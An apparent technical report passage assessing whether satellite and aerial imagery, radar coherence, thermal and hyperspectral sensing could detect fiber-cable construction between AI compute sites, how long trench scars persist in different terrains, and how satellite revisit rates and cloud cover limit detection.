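Microtrenches are borderline detectable at best. Analysts can identify lines painted on pavement at level 5.1, but road paint is made to be conspicuous. The sealant in a microtrench's saw cut resembles a repaired crack and may be nearly the same color as the road.

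Aircraft and drones can take images with **5 to 10 cm pixels**. At that resolution, a 30 cm trench is three to six pixels wide, a plow seam is one or two, and a microtrench is between half a pixel and one. HDD pits and the lids of access boxes would have clear outlines. An analyst could also see the color of conduit on a reel, which might distinguish a telecom job from a water main. *Unmanned Aerial Systems for Pipeline Inspection Monitoring and Landscape Analysis* reports a drone survey in which the strip over a pipeline differed from the surrounding farmland in both vegetation and surface. Pipeline crews usually disturb a much wider strip than fiber crews, so the result is encouraging but not a direct test of detecting fiber construction.

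### Thresholds from a study of data centers

The Federation of American Scientists' study of sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts gives resolution thresholds for the buildings at each end of a link. The analyst found that data halls, substations, generators and cooling towers can be identified in images with a resolution of 50 cm or finer. Identifying the small fans on air-cooled chillers, the boxes that cool many data centers, generally requires images sharper than 30 cm. Epoch AI likewise recommends 30 cm or finer for counting the fans on each cooling unit.

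These thresholds don't transfer directly to cable routes. A data center has many large features in a recognizable arrangement and stays in place for years. Even so, according to the study, analysts probably could not find such sites without already knowing where to look. The fan threshold may be a useful comparison for HDD, because a chiller fan is often a little under a meter across, not much wider than an HDD pit. But fans sit in regular grids on a plain metal box, so a lone pit in grass could be harder to recognize.

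### What radar adds

SAR sends out microwave pulses and forms an image from the echoes. The strength of the echoes can reveal machines, and coherence can reveal disturbed soil.

Metal machinery has flat faces and corners that return a strong radar echo. In the trial near Paris, Taleb and colleagues used Sentinel-1, a free European radar program with a listed resolution of 5 to 15 meters. It detected an excavator, a storage area and support equipment at one construction site, while Sentinel-2 images showed leveled ground and cleared vegetation there. An analyst could not have identified the excavator from the radar echo alone, but a sharp optical image showed what it was.

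Radar can also show large ditches directly, because their walls and heaps of soil change the echo. The Japan Times (2023) reported that images from Capella Space, a radar satellite company, showed anti-tank ditches stretching for 30 km near Polohy, in occupied Ukraine. These ditches would be far larger than a fiber trench.

To measure coherence, software compares two radar images taken from nearly the same position. Each pixel has a strength and a phase, meaning the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrived. For a small window of neighboring pixels, coherence is:

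γ = |Σ s₁s₂*| ÷ √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the echoes in the two images, written as complex numbers, and the star reverses the sign of the phase. The result is close to 1 if the ground hasn't changed and close to 0 if the two sets of echoes are unrelated. The radar wavelength is a few centimeters on many satellites, and digging moves soil and stones by more than a fraction of that, so their echoes no longer match.

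Measuring coherence has a big advantage over photography because a refilled trench can lower coherence even when it has the same color as the ground beside it. The satellite also needs only one image from before the work and one from after, with little else changing in between, so it doesn't have to pass while the trench is open.

Window size limits what coherence can show. Suppose, for illustration, that undisturbed ground has a coherence of 0.8 and that digging destroys coherence completely within a 1.5-meter strip. The average falls only to 0.76 in a window 30 meters wide, but to 0.56 in a window 5 meters wide, which requires a sharper radar. An estimate from 25 independent samples typically varies by about 0.05, so an analyst looking at a single window would miss the smaller drop but could see the larger one. Looking along the line would help here as well.

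Military users already look for small disturbances this way. IMSAR, which makes radars for drones, describes flying along patrol and supply routes and comparing radar images to find ground where someone may have buried a bomb. The company is describing how to use its own product and gives no detection rate. A drone can also fly the same road repeatedly at short range, which a satellite can't do.

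Digging changes soil's roughness, moisture and density, and the effects of these changes on a radar echo may vary from one soil to another. In *Mine Detection in Dry Soils Using Radar*, a U.S. Army study of minefields, Hansen, Ehlen and colleagues listed several possible sources of the radar signal from disturbed soil and were still running experiments to determine which mattered.

Radar can sometimes reach below the surface. According to the US Geological Survey, radar with a 24.5 cm wavelength on early Space Shuttle flights returned information from a few centimeters to a meter or two below loose, dry sand in the Sahara, revealing buried river channels. A plastic conduit 3 cm across is a far smaller target, and most soils are wetter, so this gives little reason to expect radar to find the cable itself.

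Vegetation severely reduces coherence because leaves and stems grow and move in the wind. Rain changes soil moisture, and therefore the echo, across an entire landscape. If a farmer plows a field between the two images, the whole field loses coherence and a trench through it no longer stands out. Smooth pavement reflects most of the pulse away from the satellite, so its echo is weak and its coherence unreliable, which makes microtrenches hard to detect. Coherence should work best on dry, bare ground with little traffic.

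### Heat and fine color differences

Thermal cameras record the heat a surface gives off. Loose soil contains more air than packed soil and conducts less heat downward, so its surface tends to warm faster in sunlight and cool faster after dark. Freshly dug soil is also often damp, and evaporation cools it. The two effects can cancel each other during the day, so the same trench could look warm, cool or invisible depending on the hour and the weather.

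SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal imagery from space, released a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Texas. The Federation of American Scientists gives the same resolution for HotSat-2, which SatVu launched in March 2026. If disturbed soil were 2 °C warmer than the field around it, a strip 1.5 meters wide would raise the average temperature of a 3.5-meter pixel by about 0.9 °C. Shade, damp ground and differing crops can easily cause variations of that size. SatVu's image shows cooling systems and substations, so it is an inference that such imagery could be used to detect trenches.

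Running engines are warmer than soil, but they are small. On IEEE's infrared scale, detecting individual warm vehicles takes level 4 imagery, which has a resolved distance of 1.2 to 2.5 meters. An excavator might show up as a warm spot in a satellite image with 3.5-meter pixels, but an analyst probably couldn't recognize it. A working fiber gives off almost no heat, so thermal imagery can't trace a cable once the soil has settled.

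Multispectral cameras record several bands of light, including some that people can't see. Hyperspectral cameras divide the light into dozens or hundreds of narrow bands, which can reveal differences in minerals, moisture and organic matter. A trench may bring up subsoil that differs from the topsoil in all three. The signal would be weaker along a road, where earlier construction has mixed the ground or covered it with gravel.

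IEEE's multispectral scale includes some relevant tasks. At level 3, an analyst can detect differences in vegetation or soil moisture along a line, suggesting a fence. At level 6, an analyst can detect recently laid minefields from a regular pattern of disturbed earth or vegetation, and at level 7, foxholes from the ring of soil around them. Detecting a foxhole closely resembles detecting an HDD pit, but it requires a resolved distance of 20 to 40 cm.

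Hyperspectral satellites usually have much larger pixels. A 1.5-meter strip covers only 5% of a 30-meter pixel, and errors in the Sentinel-2 example began to climb when the share fell to about 15%. Extra bands help separate the materials mixed in a pixel, but probably not enough to make up for the strip's small share on ordinary ground. An aircraft could carry the same type of camera low enough for the strip to fill a whole pixel. Crops, leaf litter or snow over the soil would hide the difference from both, and clouds block thermal and hyperspectral satellites as they do ordinary cameras.

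### Lakes and coasts

Where a route crosses water, the main thing to look for is the ship or barge that lowers the cable to the bottom, often with a plow or water jets that bury it. Oceangoing cable ships are often 100 meters long or more, so they span at least ten pixels even in a 10-meter image. Analysts can detect the wake of a ship longer than about 90 meters at level 2, and at level 2.8 they can tell whether a ship of that length in a known port is a merchant vessel or a warship.

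Recognizing a cable ship takes more detail, probably a resolution of 50 cm or finer, because its distinguishing parts are the deck machinery and the large wheels at the bow or stern that guide the cable. Slow movement along a planned path is another clue, although survey ships and dredgers can move similarly. A lake crossing might need only a tug and a small barge with a reel. At 10-meter resolution, a 30-meter barge is three pixels long, so it could be any workboat.

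Radar helps find vessels because a metal hull is bright against calm water, but waves brighten the water and make small vessels harder to find. Radar doesn't penetrate water, and ordinary cameras see only a short way down even in clear water, so neither would normally show the cable on the bottom. A plow or jet may stir up a plume of sediment. At level 2 of the multispectral scale, analysts can trace currents by color differences in the water, so a large plume might be visible, but natural sediment would often mask it.

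At the shore, crews either dig a trench across the beach or use HDD to pass beneath it. Detecting a beach trench takes the same image detail as detecting one inland, though wet and dry sand can differ strongly in brightness. During the landing, there may also be excavators, a winch, and a line of floats supporting the cable between ship and beach. Images at 30 to 50 cm resolution should show most of this equipment. If the crew drills, the signs on land may be little more than a rig and a work area.

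### Visibility by method and sensor

In the table below, "tested" means researchers or analysts evaluated the sensor on that feature or a similar one, and "inferred" means the judgment is based on size, contrast and the calculations above. Only the radar entry for cable scars refers to cable digging itself. Every entry assumes a clear view and an image taken while the trace is fresh.

| Method or object | 10 m optical | 3 m optical | 30–50 cm optical | 5–10 cm from aircraft | Radar | Thermal or hyperspectral |
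|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open trench with soil heap | Borderline (tested on roads) | Likely on grass (inferred) | Clear (tested on narrow ditches) | Clear (inferred) | Recent cable scars at 1.2–2.5 m resolved distance (tested) | Possible on even ground (inferred) |
| Cable plowing | Seam no, wide tracks perhaps (inferred) | Doubtful (inferred) | Tracks likely in grass (tested on truck tracks), seam borderline (inferred) | Likely (inferred) | Possible with sharp radar on dry ground (inferred) | Unlikely from satellites (inferred) |
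| HDD | Pits no (inferred) | Work area perhaps, pits no (inferred) | Rig likely, pits borderline (inferred) | Pits clear (inferred) | Rig possible (inferred from excavators) | Pits unlikely from satellites (inferred) |
| Microtrenching | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Borderline at 30 cm (inferred) | Likely at 5 cm (inferred) | Unlikely (inferred) | Unlikely (inferred) |
| New poles | No (inferred) | Doubtful (inferred) | Likely (tested) | Clear (inferred) | Doubtful (inferred) | Unlikely (inferred) |
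| Existing conduit | No (inferred) | Vehicles at most (inferred) | Vehicles and perhaps a reel (inferred) | Vehicles, reel and open boxes (inferred) | Vehicles at most (inferred) | Unlikely (inferred) |
| Excavator | Doubtful (inferred) | Shapeless blob (inferred) | Recognizable (tested) | Clear (inferred) | Detectable but not recognizable (tested) | Perhaps a warm spot (inferred) |
| Cable reel | No (inferred) | Doubtful (inferred) | Visible, contents uncertain (inferred) | Clear (inferred) | Doubtful (inferred) | Unlikely (inferred) |
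| Large cable ship | Detectable as a ship (inferred) | Detectable as a ship (tested on other ships) | Probably recognizable (inferred) | Clear (inferred) | Detectable as a ship (tested on other ships) | Detectable as a ship (tested on other ships) |

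## How long do the traces last?

A buried cable route leaves traces in three stages. During construction, there is an open cut with machines beside it. Once the crew has refilled the cut, a fresh scar remains until rain, plants or new asphalt blend it into its surroundings. Some routes also leave a lasting difference in the soil or plants, which may be visible for only a few weeks a year, or only in dry years.

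The open cut is the easiest trace to recognize but the first to disappear. In the earlier 100 km example, the trenching crew took 75 working days to cover its 30 km, or two and a half days per kilometer. If a satellite photographed a given kilometer on a random one of those days, the chance of catching the open trench would be about 1 in 30. The chance of catching a plow's slit open is far smaller. A search therefore depends mostly on how long the scar lasts.

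### How a fresh scar fades

A scar is visible because the refilled soil differs from the soil beside it, and that difference can change from day to day. Freshly dug soil is often damp and dark. It turns paler as it dries, and may end up paler than the field if it contains a lot of subsoil. In that case, the scar may briefly disappear partway through drying, when the soil matches the field.

Mixed soil layers last longer than dampness. *Recovery of Productivity of Ontario Soils Disturbed by an Oil Pipeline Installation* reports chemical evidence of trench subsoil spread across the surface. Pipeline crews now try to prevent this by piling topsoil and subsoil separately and putting them back in order. Brehm and Culman (2023), in *Soil degradation and crop yield declines persist 5 years after pipeline installations*, examined three Ohio pipelines whose crews used this method. The surface soil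 still contained 2.5 percentage points more clay than nearby soil.

Rain can hide a scar or deepen it. It packs down loose soil and breaks up clods, so the surface looks more like its surroundings. But a trench that settles after heavy rain becomes a shallow groove that holds water, and on steep ground rain can wash the loose soil away. USGS reports that a four-hour storm in California's Tehachapi Mountains eroded about 270 to 560 metric tons of soil per hectare from a pipeline corridor, a layer roughly 2 to 4 cm thick.

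In moist farmland, weeds or a crop can cover a narrow trench within weeks in spring, but a trench refilled in October may stay bare until April. New grass is often a different green from old turf, so a reseeded line can remain visible after the soil is covered. A farmer can remove the surface trace in an afternoon by plowing, but even deep plowing turns over only the top 20 to 30 cm, so most of a 90 cm trench remains intact underneath.

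The fresh scar from a 30 cm fiber trench probably lasts a few weeks to a few months in cropland and up to a year or two in grass. These are estimates based on how plants grow and how farmers work, not measurements of fiber routes.

### Recovery in fields and grass

Measurements exist for pipelines, but pipeline crews disturb far more ground than fiber crews do. The work corridor for the Ohio pipelines was about 50 meters wide, eight times the width of the 6-meter strip in Zayo's plan and more than 160 times the width of Zayo's trench.

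Brehm and Culman sampled 29 sites in eight counties four to five years after construction. Corn yields in the corridor were 24% lower than in nearby parts of the same fields in 2020, and 20% lower in 2021. Soybean yields were 7% and 13% lower. The actual losses may be slightly larger, because the researchers avoided patches with unusually poor growth.

The researchers took their samples about 3 meters from the center of the trench, so the losses show the effects of heavy machines and soil piles rather than of the trench itself. That distance would be at the very edge of a fiber crew's strip. A fiber crew also probably compacts the soil less, because it uses smaller machines and makes fewer passes. The researchers measured the losses by weighing harvested crops, and a 7% loss might not be visible in a photograph.

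Similar soil damage appears elsewhere. *Pipeline installation effects on soils and plants* (Brehm and Culman, 2022) reviewed 34 studies from eight countries. Of the 28 that examined soil texture or clay content, 24 found significant changes.

The type of crop also matters. Along the Ontario pipeline, most row-crop fields still had lower yields after five years, but alfalfa at two sites seemed unaffected. Alfalfa is a hay plant that grows for several years without replanting, so it is the closest comparison here to permanent grass. Two sites are limited evidence, but they fit the expectation that a scar fades faster in moist grassland than in a cornfield.

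### Recovery in forests

In forests, the lasting trace is the gap in the trees. Oil companies in Alberta have cut more than 800,000 km of seismic lines, which are straight clearings for survey equipment. Older lines are 5 to 10 meters wide, about as wide as the strip a fiber crew clears, and newer ones are less than 3 meters wide.

*Recovery Rates of Black Spruce and Tamarack on Lowland Seismic Lines* (2025) describes five lines, each about 6 meters wide, that crews had cleared 23 to 48 years earlier. The researchers cut down or cored trees and counted their rings. New trees took 8 to 10 years to become established. Tamarack reached 3 meters after an average of 33 years, and black spruce after 38.

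Even those times are optimistic, because the researchers chose only lines where trees had started to grow back. They cite an estimate that just 40% of the 250,000 km of seismic lines in Alberta's caribou ranges will regain enough woody plants without help. But all five sites were in cold, wet lowlands, and trees in a warm climate would close the gap sooner.

A fiber route leaves this kind of trace only if the builder cuts trees. Zayo planned to follow existing roads, where there may be few trees to remove. A builder who wanted secrecy would have good reason to do the same.

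### Recovery in deserts

Construction scars in deserts can last for many decades. *Precipitation seasonality and soil texture interact to shape dryland recovery* (Terry and Adler, 2024) examines more than 5,600 km of gas pipeline corridors in the deserts of the American Southwest and the Great Basin, where bulldozers had stripped all plants from a strip up to 35 meters wide. It compares 18,239 pairs of 30-meter satellite pixels, each with one pixel in the corridor and one on undisturbed ground nearby.

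The median time for shrub cover to recover was 81 years. Only 42% of the sites were on course to regain their full plant growth within a century. The oldest corridor was only 73 years old when the data ended, so any longer times are projections.

Other work on deserts gives similar figures. *Disturbance and Plant Succession in the Mojave and Sonoran Deserts* (2010) combines results from many kinds of disturbance and estimates that the cover of long-lived plants takes 76 years to return. The original mix of species would take about 215 years if recovery continued at a steady rate. According to the same review, dirt streets are still clearly visible in ghost towns abandoned in the early 1900s. *Anthropogenic degradation of the southern California desert ecosystem* (Lovich and Bainbridge, 1999) gives a range of 50 to 300 years for plant cover and biomass to recover.

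More rain doesn't always speed recovery. *Disturbance amplifies sensitivity of dryland productivity to precipitation variability* reports that corridors had 6 to 29% less plant growth than neighboring land, and that the effects were larger and lasted longer in wetter places. A likely reason, according to Terry and Adler, is that wetter land had more plants to begin with and so has more to regain.

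A fiber route would be much harder to see in images with 30-meter pixels. A 6-meter strip fills only a fifth of a pixel that size, so even if a crew damaged the strip as badly as a bulldozer would, plant growth across the whole pixel would fall by only about 1 to 6%. Detecting the route would require sharper images, and crews that drive over shrubs without scraping them away would leave a fainter line.

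*Bidirectional recovery patterns of Mojave Desert vegetation in an aqueduct pipeline corridor* (2015) finds that the original plants could take centuries to return at the edge of a road. A scar there may last, but the ground beside it is already disturbed, so the new line contrasts little with its surroundings. Desert traces should be most useful where the cable leaves the road and crosses open country.

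### Paved streets

A filled trench leaves a strip of new asphalt, which is dark at first and turns gray over several years, although its edges often remain visible. The patch might last until the street is resurfaced, which happens roughly every one or two decades on many ordinary streets and more often on busy roads. Some patches will become unrecognizable much earlier as cracks and other repairs build up around them.

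A government that controlled the road could hide the trench line completely by repaving the full width right after the cable work. The fresh asphalt would be easy to see, but it would look like ordinary road maintenance.

### Old trenches that reappear

Some trenches become visible again long after the surface has recovered. Archaeologists have used this effect for decades to find buried ditches from the air. Historic England's *The Formation of Cropmarks* explains that a filled ditch gives plants deeper soil. Crops above it grow taller and ripen later than the rest of the field, so they show from above as a differently colored line, called a crop mark. Crops over buried walls have shallower soil, so they are stunted and ripen early.

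Crop marks show best when a lack of rain makes plants rely on moisture deep in the ground. Well-drained soils, such as those over gravel or chalk, produce them more often than clay does, and cereals show them most distinctly.

Traces of trenches can still appear after more than 100 years of plowing. *Knowledge Centre- Subject Index Main Help page*, a guide for people researching the First World War, matches a trench map from the battlefield at Bois des Buttes in France to marks in a modern image. According to the guide, though, crop marks are often visible for only a few weeks or even days.

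Those trenches were much larger than a fiber trench. A fiber trench is deep enough to reach below the plowed layer, but it may be too narrow to affect more than a row or two of plants. In Historic England's illustrated example, the ditches produce marks but the holes left by fence posts don't. Historic England also warns that pipelines and land drains cause crop marks, so an analyst who found a line in a wheat field would have to work out what was under it.

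A Greek water pipeline shows how irregular such traces can be, even over a very large pipe. *Multi-Component Remote Sensing for Mapping Buried Water Pipelines* (2025) covers a 1.5 km section that workers laid in the 1970s. The concrete pipe is 1.65 meters wide and lies 2 to 2.5 meters down. The researchers looked for it in three sets of images:

- In Google Earth's sharp historical images, they could see the route clearly on only 3 of 17 dates.
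- In some of the 221 cloud-free images from Sentinel-2, they found faint bands of pale soil along the route. The bands were 15 to 30 meters wide, much wider than the trench, possibly because water, salts and plowing had spread the change sideways.
- In near-infrared images from eight drone flights, the line appeared in one field on most dates, most clearly while the young crop was filling in. In the other field it never appeared.

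When the researchers dug, they found the pipe within 0.4 meters of the line they had drawn from Google Earth. The utility's old maps were wrong by up to 300 meters. However, the researchers started from two known access shafts and looked for marks that fit the expected route. Someone searching an unfamiliar region wouldn't have known shafts or an expected route.

### Farm drains as a test case

Farm drainage pipes are closer in size to fiber conduit. They are about 10 cm wide and lie about a meter down. The soil above them drains quickly after rain, so it dries first and looks paler than the rest of the field.

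Breitkopf, Hackel and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Deep Learning Architectures for Accurate Detection of Subsurface Tile Drainage Pipes*, trained neural networks to find these pale lines. They used 513 color Google Earth images of farmland around Sunbury, Ohio, in which people had marked the pipes by hand. Each image had 30 cm pixels and covered a square about 77 meters wide. The researchers trained on 256 images, plus altered copies, and tested the networks on the other 257.

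The researchers compared an older network with two newer designs. They measured how well each network's lines overlapped the hand-drawn ones, with 1 being a perfect score. The best newer design scored 0.70 and the older network scored 0.55. This measure penalizes lines that are even slightly out of place, so the researchers also divided each image into nine patches and checked whether the network had correctly estimated how much drainage each patch contained.

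The patch results are more useful for a search. By the researchers' counts, the best network found some drainage in 654 of the 676 patches that contained it, a recall of 97%. It also raised false alarms in 98 of the 1,637 patches without drainage, for a precision of 87%. It was much worse at judging the amount of drainage, and correctly classified only 29% of the most heavily drained patches.

These results are impressive, but there are four reasons not to expect the same for fiber:

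- All the images came from one area, and the method relies on bare soil photographed after rain. A field under crops or snow might show nothing.
- People marked the pipes by looking at the images, so a pipe that left no visible line wasn't counted as a miss. The recall is the share of visible pipes found, not the share of all pipes in the ground.
- Drainage pipes carry water away and often run in parallel rows. A sealed fiber conduit doesn't drain the soil, and it usually forms a single line. Loosely packed soil in the trench might still dry at a different rate, but the contrast would probably be weaker.
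- Pipes were common in the test, with drainage in 29% of patches. In a search for one cable, almost every patch would be empty. A false alarm rate of 6% would produce about 90 false patches per square kilometer, although many would belong to the same mistaken line.

The drains would also complicate the search for fiber trenches. About half of all farmland in Denmark has them, so software that could find trenches there would probably find many drains too.

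### What drilling and microtrenching leave

HDD leaves few traces because only the pits break the surface. Once the crew refills them, a season's growth could hide them. Each pit is closer in size to a posthole than to a ditch, so a crop mark seems unlikely. The flattened area around the drill rig is larger, but grass there should recover quickly unless the machines left deep ruts. Drilling mud that reaches the surface could leave a pale patch until someone cleans it up or rain washes it away.

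Microtrenching exposes no soil and leaves only one lasting mark, the sealed saw cut. The cut is most visible while the sealant is new and darker than the road. It gets harder to see as the sealant fades and the pavement around it cracks, and resurfacing covers it.

The access boxes and any marker signs or amplifier huts may be the longest-lasting traces of either method. A box lid covers about a dozen pixels in a 30 cm image, but soil or grass can hide it, and one lid doesn't show which way the cable runs.

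### Searching old images

If inspectors begin to suspect that two AI compute sites share a training run, they can search stored images of the land between them for traces of cable construction. This works only if a satellite or aircraft captured a clear image while a trace was visible. Knowing both ends of the route makes this much easier than searching a whole country.

The best traces to start with are permanent ones, such as amplifier huts and forest clearings. An analyst can date one by checking an image from the middle of the archive, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 64 usable images, six checks are enough to find the two dates between which the trace appeared.

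This shortcut doesn't work for traces that come and go. If a line is visible on 3 dates out of 17, as the Greek pipeline was, an analyst would need about 12 images for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. That estimate is too optimistic because it assumes the dates are independent, and two of the three dates when the pipeline was visible were only a month apart, in the summer of 2011. A dozen images from wet springs might show nothing, so variety in season and weather matters more than the number of images.

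Dating the construction is harder than finding the line. The Greek pipeline was already more than 20 years old on the first of the three dates when the researchers could see it clearly. A crop mark that first appears in an image after a treaty takes effect could therefore come from a trench dug decades earlier. To show that the route was new, an analyst would need an image of the digging or the fresh scar, or an earlier image without the line, taken in a similar season with a similar crop and soil moisture.

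Archived images are most useful when other evidence has already narrowed the search. In Ohio, Brehm and Culman located buried pipeline trenches using roadside markers, construction drawings and online aerial photos from the year of installation. They already knew that a pipeline crossed each field and when crews had built it. Inspectors could get similar information about a cable from a company record or an informant.

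Traces disappear fastest in farmland, where a season can erase nearly all of them, and last longest in open desert. Archived radar images might show some of what ordinary photographs missed, but only if the archive includes one image from shortly before the work and one from shortly after.

The table assumes images sharp enough to show each trace. The times for open work come from the assumptions in the earlier examples, and the times for fresh scars are estimates.

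| Method and setting | Open work at one spot | Fresh scar | Long-term trace | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open trenching, cropland | Hours to days | Weeks to months, or until plowing | Possible crop or soil marks for days or weeks at a time, even decades later | Moderate for larger trenches and drains, weak for fiber |
| Open trenching, moist grassland | Hours to days | Up to a year or two | Perhaps a faint line in drought | Weak |
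| Open trenching, forest | Hours to days | Months to a few years | Gap in the trees for 30 years or more, if the crew cut any | Good for clearings of similar width in cold lowlands |
| Open trenching, desert | Hours to days | Years | Decades or longer away from roads | Good for bulldozed corridors, weak for a narrow trench |
| Open trenching, paved street | Hours to days | Several years as a dark patch | Patch edges until resurfacing, perhaps 10 to 20 years | Weak |
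| Cable plowing, cropland or grassland | Minutes | Days to a few months | Unlikely | Weak |
| Cable plowing, desert | Minutes | Months to years | Vehicle tracks, possibly for decades | Weak |
| HDD, any unpaved ground | One or two days (pits only) | Weeks to months, longer in desert | Access boxes and any marker signs | Weak |
| Microtrenching, paved street | Up to a day | Months to a few years as a dark line | Faint sealed line until resurfacing | Weak |
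| Hanging on poles, any setting | Hours | Little or none | Poles and cable for as long as the line stands | Good, because the objects stay in view |
| Existing conduit, any setting | Hours | None | Nothing new | Good, because crews don't dig |

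## How often is the same ground photographed?

A scar that lasts two weeks is useful only if a satellite takes a good picture of it in that time. Satellite companies usually advertise how many times a day they could image a place, and that number includes passes when no picture is taken.

BlackSky, an American company whose small satellites take images to order, can photograph many strategic locations up to 15 times a day between dawn and dusk, according to the company risk statements in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. NASA tested an earlier version of the fleet in 2022 and 2023. Neigh, Policelli and Nickeson (2024), in *Commercial Satellite Data Acquisition Program BlackSky Principal Investigator Evaluation Summary*, put its capability at about eight images a day. When NASA's researchers ordered images of more than 1,000 sites around the world within one year, 86% of the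 collections succeeded.

That rate is high, but a collection could count as successful without producing a clear image. By default, customers couldn't set the cloud limit below 30% of the image. On the most expensive tier, they couldn't set a limit at all and paid even for an image that showed only cloud. The pixels were about 1 meter wide, and blur spread a thin line over roughly two and a half of them. Some images were also more than 20 meters out of place, over three times the width of the strip that Zayo's crews planned to use. Errors that large would make it hard to compare images from before and after digging. BlackSky's newer satellites may do better in all these respects.

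### Orbits and pointing

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth 14 or 15 times a day while the planet turns beneath it, so each pass crosses different ground. A Sentinel-2 satellite points straight down and photographs a strip 290 km wide. The equator is about 40,000 km around, so covering it takes 138 strips, or about ten days of passes. Two satellites cut this to five days.

Sharper cameras cover less ground at once. A single satellite photographing a strip 13 km wide would need about seven months to cover the equator. Operators of sharp satellites therefore tilt them toward places that customers have ordered images of, which may be hundreds of kilometers to either side of the satellite's path, rather than trying to photograph everything. Tilting lets a satellite photograph those places more often, but it misses whatever it could have photographed in another direction. In a slanted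 view, each pixel also covers more ground, and trees or banks can hide a trench.

Most imaging satellites follow orbits that cross each place at about the same local time, often near 10:30 a.m. or 1:30 p.m. A crew that digs 400 meters of trench between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m. has opened only about 140 meters by 10:30. Most of BlackSky's satellites pass over at varying times of day, including some late afternoons, when more of the trench is open. Their orbits don't go beyond 53.5° north or south, a range that includes Beijing and all of the contiguous United States but not Moscow. In NASA's test, BlackSky had only two satellites for places closer to the poles, and both were near the end of their working lives.

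### The fleets in late 2026

Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 follow fixed schedules, so they photograph places even if no one has requested images of them. Each Sentinel-1 radar satellite repeats its path every 12 days, and a pair does so every 6, according to *Sentinel-1 Mission Status* by Miranda, Pinheiro and colleagues. In *Sentinel-1 orbital reconfiguration dates* (2026), the European Space Agency plans to restore the six-day interval on June 24 with two newer satellites, 1C and 1D. The older 1A was to stop five days later, according to NASA.

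The radar can run for at most 30 minutes of each orbit in its detailed modes. With the 250 km wide strips usual over land, each satellite can image up to about 44 million square kilometers a day. eoPortal, an online directory of space missions, lists detail as fine as 5 meters and strips as wide as 400 km, but in different modes.

Sentinel-2 images the same ground every five days with two satellites, or about every three days with three, according to CESBIO's *Three Sentinel-2 satellites instead of two*. The third is Sentinel-2A, an old satellite that ESA kept running for extra coverage. As of March 2026, ESA planned to use it until May and was considering an extension to the end of 2027 (Albani, 2026), so five days is the safer figure. Dividing the world's land area by five gives about 30 million square kilometers imaged a day.

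The Federation of American Scientists names Planet, Vantor (formerly Maxar) and Airbus as common commercial sources of sharper images. BlackSky's newest satellites have a resolution of 35 cm. BlackSky announced daily service at that resolution in March 2026 and put a fifth satellite of this type into service in September, according to NewsBreak's *BlackSky Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The figure of 15 looks a day includes the older satellites, which take less sharp images.

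The table's figures for Planet, Vantor, Airbus, the radar companies and Jilin-1 are rounded. These fleets change from year to year, so the numbers are best taken as orders of magnitude.

| System | Pixel size or resolution | Revisit at best | Daily area, or what limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1 (two radar satellites) | 5 m in the finest mode | 6 days | Up to about 90 million km² |
| Sentinel-2 (two satellites) | 10 m | 5 days | About 30 million km² |
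| Planet's small satellites | About 3 m | About daily | Most of the world's land |
| Vantor | About 30 cm | Up to 15 times a day in some places | A few million km², mostly to order |
| Airbus's sharpest satellites | 30 cm | About daily | About 1 million km², to order |
| BlackSky | 35 cm (newest) or about 1 m | Up to 15 times a day in some places | Small frames, to order |
| ICEYE, Capella and Umbra (radar) | 25 cm or finer in the sharpest modes | Several times a day in some places | Sharpest scenes only a few kilometers across |
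| Jilin-1 (China) | 50 to 75 cm for many satellites | Dozens of times a day | Sharp images mostly to order |

The satellite fleets that photograph the most ground produce images too coarse to show a fiber trench clearly, and someone has to choose where to point the satellites that take sharper images.

### Many looks at one place, few at a region

Each image from BlackSky's older satellites covered about 4 by 6 km. Covering a 100 by 100 km area takes 417 of these images, even with no overlap. BlackSky now also sells an image two frames long, for places such as large airports and ports.

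Suppose a satellite can take one frame every ten seconds during a two-minute pass, or 12 frames per pass. Eight passes a day would then produce 96 frames, and the fleet would need more than four days to cover the square once. The same fleet could photograph a single point eight times a day. These figures assume clear skies and no other customers, so real coverage would be slower.

A customer's orders can compete with each other for the satellites, as well as with other customers' orders. NASA's researchers found this happened when the places they ordered were close together. Someone photographing a cable route would have the same problem, because a straight 100 km route needs at least 17 frames end to end. BlackSky sells reserved capacity that avoids competition over a chosen area, but each reservation leaves less capacity for other customers.

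NASA collected 8,604 images for the test, and its team had specially ordered 88% of them. At 24 square kilometers each, the ordered images would cover about 180,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Missouri, if none overlapped. NASA's budget probably limited that total more than the satellites did, but a year of orders from one large customer still would not have covered a medium-sized country once.

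Searching is much easier when both ends of a suspected link are known. A corridor 100 km long and 20 km wide takes about 83 frames, which fits within one day's passes in the example above. Examining the images would take longer. In *Detection via Persistence*, Smartt, Lee and colleagues (2019) estimate that a skilled analyst may be able to search only 100 to 250 square kilometers a day. At that rate, one analyst would need 8 to 20 days to search the corridor once, by which time the crew could have moved several kilometers.

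A larger search would have to combine the two types of satellite, using coarse, frequent images to choose where to take sharp ones. Analysts call this tip and cue. For example, a faint new line in a 3-meter image could prompt a 30 cm image the next day, which would show whether there was a trench. The approach fails if the coarse image doesn't show the line, which is likely with plowing and close to certain with HDD.

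### Cloud and the chance of a clear look

Cloud covers about two-thirds of the Earth at any moment and a little over half of its land. The long-term average is roughly 20% over much of the Sahara, 30% in the deserts of the American Southwest, and 70% or more in northwestern Europe and parts of the Amazon and Congo basins. A place with a dry season may be clear for months.

If each attempt has the same chance q of producing a clear look, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one clear look in n attempts is:

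P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The term (1 − q)ⁿ is the chance that all n attempts fail. For average land, a reasonable value of q is 0.4, which would follow if the operator filled four out of five orders and the ground were clear half the time. With four attempts during the 14 days a scar lasts, the chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. An open cut that lasts two days might get only one attempt, with a 40% chance of success.

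| Attempts | Cloudy region (q = 0.2) | Average land (q = 0.4) | Desert (q = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% | 84% |
| 4 | 59% | 87% | 97% |
| 8 | 83% | 98% | over 99% |

These are the chances of getting a usable image, but an analyst must also recognize the scar in it. If an analyst would do so in half of the clear images, q falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of success over four attempts falls from 87% to 59%.

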